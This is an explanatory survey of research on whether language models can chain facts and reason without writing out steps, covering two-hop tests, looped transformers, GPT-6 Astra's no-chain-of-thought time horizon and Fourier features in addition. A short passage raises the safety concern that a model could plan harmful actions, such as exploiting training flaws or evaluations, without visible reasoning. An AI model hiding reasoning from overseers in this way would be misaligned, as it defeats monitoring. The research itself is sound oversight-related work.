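The account from Wang and colleagues fits this pattern fairly well. A real fact about Scala may have served as a second hop somewhere in the pretraining text, so the model may already store a copy of it in its upper layers. A fact about Hay that appears only on its own in fine-tuning would have no such copy. Balesni and colleagues also note that each of their invented bridge entities appears in only two facts. A real language like Scala appears in many facts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, so training is more likely to give it one consistent representation.

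Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, has since tested whether the failure comes from the form of the bridge, the model's internal representation of the intermediate answer. When fine-tuning teaches a model that a person has become a citizen of Japan, the model often still names the old country's leader if asked for the head of state of that person's country. Shi took the original model's vector for "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted it at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]". In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, depending on the earlier training method. The second lookup, from country to head of state, evidently still worked, but fine-tuning had not produced a representation of the country that this lookup could use.

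Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls the vector at such phrases towards the vector the model produces when it reads "Japan". On the test with fictional people and real things, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, without training on any two-hop questions. It could have scored at most 67%, its accuracy when the question named the real thing directly. This is good evidence that much of the failure came from the way fine-tuning stores facts. But Shi studied only bridges that the model already knew, so the complete failure on two invented facts still has no tested explanation.

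### How real facts can mislead

A test can underestimate a model's ability to chain facts if the facts are invented, and overestimate it if they are real. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is supposed to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But it could also answer "United States" because Johansson is American and the two names often appear together, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

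Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that shortcuts are a serious problem. For 85% of the questions in an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public text collection.

They built a new test of 7,232 questions, starting with pairs of facts that are well known separately but that people rarely combine, such as a person's year of birth and that year's Nobel laureate in literature. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of them. Finally, they asked each model the question with the name left out ("In the year the person was born, ...") and excluded the question for any model that still answered correctly.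 A model's score was the share of two-hop questions it got right among those where it knew both facts.

Without writing the steps, the two best of 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored 8.4% and 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. A similar test without the precautions against shortcuts gave scores about three times as high on average.

Accuracy varied widely with the type of bridge. Both models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only about 6% when it was a year. Years are the bridge in 96% of the questions, so they largely determine the overall score, while the high score for countries comes from at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in the training data.

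The precautions cannot be complete because the training data of most models are secret. For OLMo 7B, a small model with public training data, Yang and colleagues could check every training sequence. They found 110 questions where the model knew both facts and was probably not guessing, and it answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training. For 12 of those 13, it had learned the single facts first. So even a small model can develop some ability to chain facts in ordinary pretraining, though it was rare in this one.

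A 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, cited by Balesni and colleagues, found both circuits that take the two steps and circuits that go directly to the answer. A correct answer to a question about real facts may therefore come from a mixture of the two.

### Chains of unrelated real facts

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on chains of real but almost unrelated facts. Most of the chains pass through a number, as in the question about Tesla. In one three-hop example, the model must name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Text that mentions Pushkin and the goldenrod together must be very rare, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

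Greenblatt also avoided first steps that use a description almost like a name. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to refer to Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as a synonym for his name, which would leave only one hop.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, without filler | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
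| Claude Opus 4, without filler | 17% | 5% |
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |

The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt prefilled its replies, allowed at most 20 tokens, and counted an answer as wrong if the response included any reasoning. There is still a small chance that the model did some reasoning that the response didn't show. Its failure on four-hop questions is evidence against this, since hidden reasoning would have helped there too.

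Lack of knowledge does not explain the errors, at least in Claude Opus 4.5. It got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. But when it had to answer immediately, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores on two and three hops look like the result of independent errors. If each link between facts works 60% of the time, two links should work 36% of the time, close to the 34% it scored on three hops. Three links should work about 22% of the time, but the model scored near chance on four hops. It may have too few layers left for the fourth lookup, but the comparison is rough because the four-hop questions use somewhat different facts.

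A related test separates recalling several facts from chaining them. In 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out the steps, and proposed two questions to test this. The easier question asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). A model can recall both numbers in parallel, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

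On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 scored 86% when it only had to add two numerical facts and 7% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. It can reliably recall the elements, so the difficulty is in using a number it has just computed to look up another fact.

### The same chain with the facts in the prompt

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the facts for each hop as tables in the prompt. For a question about the Nobel Prize in Physics, the table listed years and winners. This makes the natural task synthetic, because the model can find each answer by matching text, without already knowing the facts. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, without writing any steps.

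Opus 4.5's poor results from memory on two and three hops must come from how the facts are retrieved. Both versions used the same model and the same kind of chain, so a lack of layers or a general inability to chain can't explain the difference. Attention can search the prompt at any layer, so a table entry is available whenever the bridge is ready. A fact in the model's weights is available only at the layers that store it, and only if the bridge has a form that those layers respond to. Recall may also use more layers than matching text does, leaving fewer for the rest of the chain.

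Opus 4.5 can chain three facts in a single pass when the facts are given in tables, but it does much worse when it has to recall them. A researcher who tested it only with tables would greatly overestimate what it can do with its own knowledge, and one who tested it only from memory might wrongly conclude that it cannot chain three facts in a single pass.

### What does each kind of fact measure?

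Invented facts are best for showing that a model can chain facts at all. Nobody has written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, so even 20% accuracy on questions like who created her favourite language is convincing. Failures with invented facts mostly show how well a model can use facts it has just learned by fine-tuning, and are weak evidence about facts it learned in pretraining. They matter to a developer who wants to update a model. For example, a model taught that a country has a new head of state may repeat the new fact and still draw conclusions from the old one.

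Tests on real facts measure how well a model can chain knowledge from ordinary training, where facts appear repeatedly and in varied contexts, unlike in fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences. A failure is informative if the model knows both single facts, but a success is evidence of chaining only to the extent that the researcher has ruled out guesses and direct associations. Scores also depend heavily on which facts are chosen, so a single percentage for "two-hop reasoning" means little without the list of questions. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% with better-known facts, and in the test by Yang and colleagues, the same models scored over 80% when the bridge was a country and about 6% when it was a year.

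The small-network result that transferred best is from Wang and colleagues. Their 8-layer network could not combine facts it had seen only separately in training, and neither could GPT-4o when it learned such facts by fine-tuning. Extending this result to everything a large model knows was a mistake. It is unknown whether the training-data requirement that Yao and colleagues measured also transfers. Large models' scores do fall steeply with each added hop, but nobody has counted how many chains of each length their training text contains.

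Recall of trivia may be the wrong test of whether a model could plan something harmful without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model reasoning about a flaw in its training, or about how its developers evaluate it, might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt or know them very well. That situation is closer to the tables, where Opus 4.5 chained three facts without error, than to the question about Tesla.

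## Do methods for reasoning inside the network, first tested on puzzles, work in large models?

An ordinary forward pass never returns to a lower layer, so a model may recall Tesla's age at death only after passing the layers that could look up the element with that atomic number. Researchers have tried three ways to get more reasoning out of a network without having it write words: removing written steps during training, feeding vectors back in place of words, and running the same layers several times per token. All three did well on puzzles, but the first two helped less with word problems. The third has spread to larger language models, reportedly including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which answers far more questions immediately than OpenAI's earlier models did.

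### Removing the written steps

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to write out their steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model can first learn to write the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. The beginning of this working is then removed, and training continues until the model can do without it. Each later stage removes more, until only the question and answer remain. Huang and colleagues' proof about parity covers an idealised version of this procedure.

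With this training, the smallest version of GPT-2 multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The same network trained directly on questions and answers could not get past four digits. The method helped less on the word problems of GSM8K, where it recovered less than half of the benefit of writing out the steps. Mistral 7B scored 51% after training had removed the steps, compared with 38% when trained to answer immediately and 68% when it wrote its steps.

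This is likely because every nine-digit multiplication uses the same steps in the same order, so the layers can learn one fixed procedure. Word problems need different operations each time, and the model first has to work out which ones.

Other models have scored higher than 51% when answering word problems immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84% and GPT-6 Astra 97% on GSM1K, a newer set written to resemble GSM8K, without writing out any reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either model had the kind of training Deng and colleagues used.

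### Feeding vectors back instead of words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the top layer's vector back into the network as the next input, instead of the token chosen from it. After a few such rounds, the model returns to producing words. Each round adds as much serial depth as a written token would. They trained the model by replacing written reasoning steps with vectors in stages, much as Deng and colleagues had deleted such steps in stages.

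"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a logic puzzle created for the paper. ProsQA lists statements about invented categories, such as "every wumpus is a yumpus", and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. Many chains of statements don't reach the answer, so the network has to search.

| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
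|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Written steps gradually removed | 98.2% | 30.0% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |

Most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA seems to come from the staged training. The network with its steps removed did just as well without vectors, and when Hao and colleagues replaced Coconut's vectors with plain pause tokens but kept the staged training, the network still scored 96.6%. They suggest a different explanation, that Coconut does well on the puzzle because a vector, unlike a word, can represent several branches of the search at once. The vectors matter more on GSM8K, where pause tokens reached only 24.1%, but written steps remained the best method there.

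Choosing a method by its score on the logic puzzle would have meant dropping written steps, which scored highest on word problems. Coconut's advantage over answering immediately also shrank when Hao and colleagues moved from GPT-2 to Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training Coconut is also slow, because each vector depends on the one before and the system cannot process them all in parallel.

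The Full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, revives the idea in a different form. Sebastian Raschka describes it in a September 2026 article on these designs. The model still writes every word, but it also mixes the previous token's final vector into the input for the next token, which carries over more information than the word alone. With this design, a base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to competition problems with no loss of accuracy. The shortening disappeared after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The study also did not test whether adding layers would have shortened the solutions.

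### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It processes the text through its 22 layers, then passes the resulting vectors through all 22 again, so it applies 44 layers in total but stores the weights of only 22.

This saves memory for weights but hardly any computation. Each token still passes through 44 layers, and each pass produces its own keys and values, so the KV cache is as large as in an ordinary 44-layer model. In Nanbeige's tests, sharing one cache between the two passes halved its size but made the model worse.

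The idea dates back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly and let each position stop at a different time. After every pass, a small trained function gave each position a probability of stopping, and the position stopped once its probabilities added up to more than a threshold. Easy words could therefore stop after one or two passes, while harder words went through several.

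Loops should help especially with chains of facts. If the network works out Tesla's age only after the layers that store the names of the elements have run, a second pass runs those layers again with the age available. The experiments by Wang and colleagues on invented facts support this, because their network did better on the reserved facts when its lower and upper layers shared weights.

#### The case from synthetic tasks

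Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues argue in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that many reasoning problems need a lot of depth but few parameters. Adding a long list of numbers is one example, because it repeats the same operation.

Another of their tasks is p-hop lookup within a string. Each hop goes from the current letter to its most recent earlier copy, then to the letter after that copy. In the string B D A B C A, the first hop goes from the final A to the A in third place, then to the B after it. The second hop goes from that B to the B in first place, then to D, which is the answer for two hops.

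A network can double the number of hops it has followed at each step instead of taking them one by one. Once every position holds the result of one hop, combining each result with the one it points to gives two hops, and repeating this gives four, then eight. Sixteen hops take four doublings, plus a few layers for setup. The doubling step is the same each time, so the network can reuse one set of weights for all of them.

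In the experiments, k layers looped L times performed nearly as well as a network with k × L different layers, and far better than k layers used once. On these tasks, a network could therefore perform almost as well without most of its parameters, as long as its depth stayed the same. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of a chain of thought with T loops.

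#### Loops on ordinary language

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models with roughly a billion parameters. The looped models predicted text less well than ordinary models of the same depth and were worse at recalling facts. On reasoning tests, they came close to the ordinary models and sometimes beat them. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so going from four loops to eight raised it about as much as going from one to two.

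Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) tried many more loops in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers prepare the input, four form the loop, and two produce the output. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The loop also receives the prepared input on every pass, so the original question stays available. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that they could choose any number afterwards. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, stopped improving after about eight loops, as Raschka reports, whereas scores on GSM8K and a programming test kept improving with more.

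ByteDance's Ouro models (2025) run a longer stack fewer times. The version with 2.6 billion parameters passes each token through 48 layers four times, or 192 layers in all. Its developers reported that it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so it needs nearly as much computation as the largest of those models. The models it matched were also trained on different data.

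Ouro's developers attributed its advantage to better use of knowledge, since looping did not let the model store more. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka also summarises, separated the two effects and likewise found that looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged. This finding from synthetic tasks has transferred well, at least to models of a few billion parameters.

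A fair test compares a looped model with an ordinary one that needs the same computation and memory to run. *SMELT* (September 2026) did this for models with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors. It matched computation per token, parameters and cache size by making the looped model narrower and adding specialised feed-forward networks, of which each token uses only a few. According to its fitted curves, the looped design needs 6.8 to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well, which is a useful but modest saving.

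Tests on small models alone could have given the wrong answer about looped transformers. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) studies a looped design in which a trained router decides how many passes each token gets. The ordinary transformer performed better at 135 million parameters, but the looped design caught up at larger sizes and often performed better when training compute was limited.

On synthetic tasks, a few layers looped many times can replace a deep network, but this has not become a standard way to build large models. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation. According to a literature survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, which an AI model wrote and the post's author largely did not check, the largest looped model to date, the 20-billion-parameter Loopie, also uses two loops.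 The survey also cites an experiment in which simple looped transformers became worse at three to six loops and collapsed at nine. The small networks could give up most of their parameters because adding numbers or following pointers requires almost no stored knowledge, whereas a language model needs those parameters to store facts.

### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

Two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, likewise describes loops in part of the network. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited how far it used the technique. Kahn also cites studies in which looping saved 50 to 90% of the computing power, far more than SMELT found at matched compute.

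OpenAI has not published a loop count or said which layers repeat. The only figure comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who put the depth of its current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers loops highly likely but points out that this statement would also fit an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* infers three or four loops from the same statement, but this number is a guess.

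It is also unclear how the statement counts depth. In most looped models, each pass attends only to the same pass at earlier tokens, so depth per token has a fixed limit. Geiping and colleagues describe a variant with a shared cache, in which an early pass at one token can use the result of a late pass at the previous token. Depth can then build up from token to token without the intermediate results being written out in words. Nothing public indicates that Astra does this, but a figure for depth per token would not rule it out.

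### What Astra can answer immediately

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the set of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought is "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models. The most detailed public figures are in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which applies the tests from *Think Fast* to Astra.

| Task, answered immediately | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
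| Multi-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 tests, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. Multi-hop lookup was the test most like the p-hop task on which small looped networks excelled. Astra made no errors on it for chains of up to ten hops, the longest tested.

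Test conditions differed slightly between the two models. Astra received a new system prompt that told it to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking anything. It also answered each question once, while GPT-5.5 answered eight times with some randomness. GPT-5.5 might also have scored higher with the new prompt, but the prompt can hardly explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

Astra still fails most Sudoku and KenKen puzzles, which is some evidence against the view that it has become good at serial reasoning in general. KenKen is like Sudoku, but marked groups of cells must also produce given sums or products. Both puzzles can be worked through by repeatedly eliminating possibilities, and a network with loops seems ideal for that.

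### How a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes depends on imaginary tests

To estimate a model's no-CoT time horizon, researchers fit a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is 50%), and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For the 31 tests with short answers, the best fit for Astra is h = 2.5 hours and s = 0.28. This curve is so flat that making a task ten times as long lowers the success rate only from 50% to 35%. It implies that Astra can immediately solve about 27% of problems that take a person 96 hours, which is hard to believe. The fit goes wrong because Astra scores at least 98% on ten tests and the suite has few long tasks that would show where it fails. The 95% interval for h runs from 13 minutes to beyond anything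 the suite can measure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* therefore adds ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would score zero on all of them. It adds ten to balance the ten real tests that Astra had nearly mastered. With these additions, the estimated horizon falls to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour.

The estimated horizon depends on which tests are included. Adding twenty imaginary tests starting at one hour gives a horizon of 13 minutes, while adding a single one at 32 hours gives 1.6 hours. Leaving out the nearly mastered tests and adding none gives 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. The published judgement of 15 to 40 minutes is reasonable given these figures, but it rests on assumed zero scores as well as on measurements.

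The imaginary tests have less effect on the 80% horizon, the task length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time. It is 1 minute without them and 1.5 minutes with them. So even if the 50% horizon is about half an hour, Astra is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

For comparison, GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used only competition mathematics and found horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI includes these results along with the institute's warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figures are roughly right, the horizon rose much faster than *Think Fast* predicted. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* forecast a median of more than 7 minutes by 2028.

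However, human time is a poor common scale for these tasks. When each task is fitted separately, Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, 1.5 minutes for Sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen. A horizon averaged over many tests therefore depends on which tests are included, as well as on how long they take.

### Hand-made chains of clues

Rohan Subramani suspected that Astra had been trained on the competition problems and wrote 24 new questions to check. Most require chaining several facts. One asks for the physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

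The most informative questions end with the same steps, but each successive question starts earlier in the chain of reasoning. They all ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor who has an airport named after him. Subramani left the answers out of the public post so that future models would not train on them.

| How the question identifies the airport | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
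|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| It serves the capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The final drop seems to come from the longer chain. A missing fact is an unlikely cause, since Einstein's birthplace is well known. But each row is one question asked 20 or 50 times, so the wording could matter a great deal.

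Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol's is two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one of the 24 questions. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts per model. A person who knew the facts could answer most of these questions in under two minutes, including those that Astra gets wrong, which is another reason not to interpret the half-hour horizon as half an hour of general thought.

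### Why did Astra improve so much?

Leaked test questions cannot be the main explanation for Astra's advantage, because it was as large on Subramani's new questions as on the older tests. Memorisation could still have raised Astra's score in competition mathematics. But filler raised that score by a further 12 points, and a model that had memorised the answers should have gained little from the extra positions.

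OpenAI attributes the no-CoT gains to general progress. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that with improved pretraining, models become much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. The 25-point gain on graduate-level science fits this explanation, since those questions test knowledge as well as reasoning. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but this does not rule out loops as a cause of the no-CoT scores.

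Subramani finds the appeal to general intelligence unsatisfying, because some specific mechanism must allow the model to retrieve more facts one after another. This objection is only partly right, because better pretraining could produce a leap on long chains just by making each lookup more reliable, provided that the network already had enough layers for every lookup. If each of five lookups works 75% of the time, the whole chain works 24% of the time. At 95% per lookup, it works 77% of the time.

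Subramani favours loops, which give a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and pass on a whole vector instead of the single word that a chain of thought passes on. This view fits the small-network experiments and Astra's perfect score on multi-hop lookup, but it fits the Sudoku results less well.

Pachocki's limit on depth counts against loops less than it may seem to. *Think Fast* roughly estimated from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the no-CoT horizon. By that estimate, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, while the UK institute's figures show an increase of between eight and nine times. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, but the relevant comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose depth is secret. However, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, by a contributor to *Think Fast*, warns that the estimate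 has several confounders and that repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

Loops and better pretraining probably both contributed to the gain, but the public evidence is not enough to tell how much each contributed. Astra differs from its predecessors in data, training and perhaps size, as well as architecture.

### The comparison that would settle it

A controlled comparison would train at least three models on the same data. The first would loop its layers, the second would have the same total depth but separate weights for each layer, and the third would run the first model's layers only once. Comparing the first two would show the effect of repeating weights, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of extra depth. Because the three would use different amounts of compute, a further pair, one looped and one not, would show whether looping improves results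 for the same training compute. All the models would answer newly written questions under the same prompt, without writing out their reasoning.

SMELT is the closest large-scale test, but its main result is about how well models predict text, which is weak evidence of how well they answer five-hop questions. Saunshi and colleagues did compare looped and ordinary models of around a billion parameters on reasoning.

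OpenAI could learn a lot from Astra alone by changing the number of loops and repeating the tests. Ryan Greenblatt has asked publicly whether OpenAI could easily increase the number, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The result would be clear only if Astra had been trained with varying numbers of loops, as Huginn was. Otherwise, accuracy might drop with fewer loops only because the model hadn't been trained to run with that number.

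As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public comparisons of this kind for a frontier model, and no public no-CoT measurements of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

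## Do large models add and learn the way small networks do on modular arithmetic?

GPT-6 Astra's scores don't show how it reaches its answers, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine its internal states. Researchers know much more about how smaller language models add two numbers. They first analyzed a tiny network that does modular addition, then found some of the same parts in models trained on ordinary text. Like the tiny network, these language models represent numbers partly as angles. But their methods are less tidy, and one model doesn't use the tiny network's method even for questions about months, which it would suit perfectly.

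The tiny network also learned in an unusual way called grokking, generalising long after it had memorised its training examples. Language models seem to learn arithmetic gradually, and some of what researchers now call grokking in large models is a different phenomenon.

### Adding on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out how it does so. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and converts the total back into a number. For example, each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 8 + 7 becomes 240 + 210 = 450 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

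The network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It has to combine the coordinates, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees.

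To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. Modulo 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could put one of them ahead.

The network solves this by using several dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second 12-hour dial moves 150 degrees per hour. On that dial, 3 still scores 1, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives 3 a total of 2, and no other hour has a total above 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five dials.

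Their evidence is unusually complete for a claim about mechanism. When they removed the five frequencies that correspond to the dials, the network's performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. A formula with only five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

But even small networks trained on this task don't all use the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a slightly different design learns a second algorithm, which they call the pizza. Like the clock, it places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 7, the midpoint lies at 225 degrees, and for 1 and 2 it lies at 45 degrees. Both pairs add up to 3 modulo 12, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own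 line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to.

This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. A pizza network for addition modulo 59 got 33% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91% with three.

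Zhong and colleagues got the pizza algorithm by holding the attention weights constant, which stopped the network from using attention to multiply. As they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the algorithm the networks tended to learn changed abruptly. So the claim that small transformers add on a clock was too broad, even for one-layer networks on one task. But the clock also appears outside its original setting. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both grokking and the trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

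### Angles in language models

Although ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as a whole, its last digit does: 7 + 8 ends in 5, which is addition modulo 10.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) to add numbers up to 260. The model got 99.7% of new sums right. They then split each layer's contribution into waves along the number line. Fourier features are patterns made of a few such waves.

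The strongest fast waves repeated every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with period 10 identifies the last digit. Slow waves, with long periods, give the approximate size. For 15 + 93, the slow waves favour numbers near 108, and the fast waves distinguish 108 from its neighbours.

To test whether the model relies on these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed the slow or the fast ones from the output of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

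| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward layers do most of the estimating, while attention contributes more to the exact digits. The errors support this. Removing slow waves from the feed-forward layers tended to make the model miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still get the last digit right, whereas removing fast waves from attention made it miss by less than 6.

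Pretraining was essential. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL's architecture on the same sums from random weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, had no Fourier features, and was often off by one. The smallest GPT-2 reached 54% from random weights, but 100% when they gave it a pretrained model's number vectors and kept those fixed. A researcher who had studied only a network trained on ordinary addition would have got the wrong idea of how GPT-2 XL adds, and modular addition was the better guide even though it is the less natural task.

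Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J (6B), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them on arithmetic. The models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively on sums of two numbers below 100. In all three, the vector for a number was well described by the number's position on a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 27, for example, is seven tenths of the way round the circle with period 10 and 27 hundredths of the way round the one with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a helix, because a point that moves along a line as it goes round a circle traces one.

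To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's vector for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The rise was 86% as large as with the model's own vector for the right number. With a polynomial curve that had the same number of terms as the helix, it was 37% as large.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the clock algorithm.

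But they acknowledge that they couldn't find the step in which the model combines the two angles and don't know how it does so. That step matters because the clock and the pizza start from the same circles and can end with the same answer, but differ in how they combine the two points. In the GPT-J experiments, the representations before and after this step look as the clock algorithm predicts, which is good evidence for the helix and weaker evidence for the clock.

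### An algorithm or a bag of rules?

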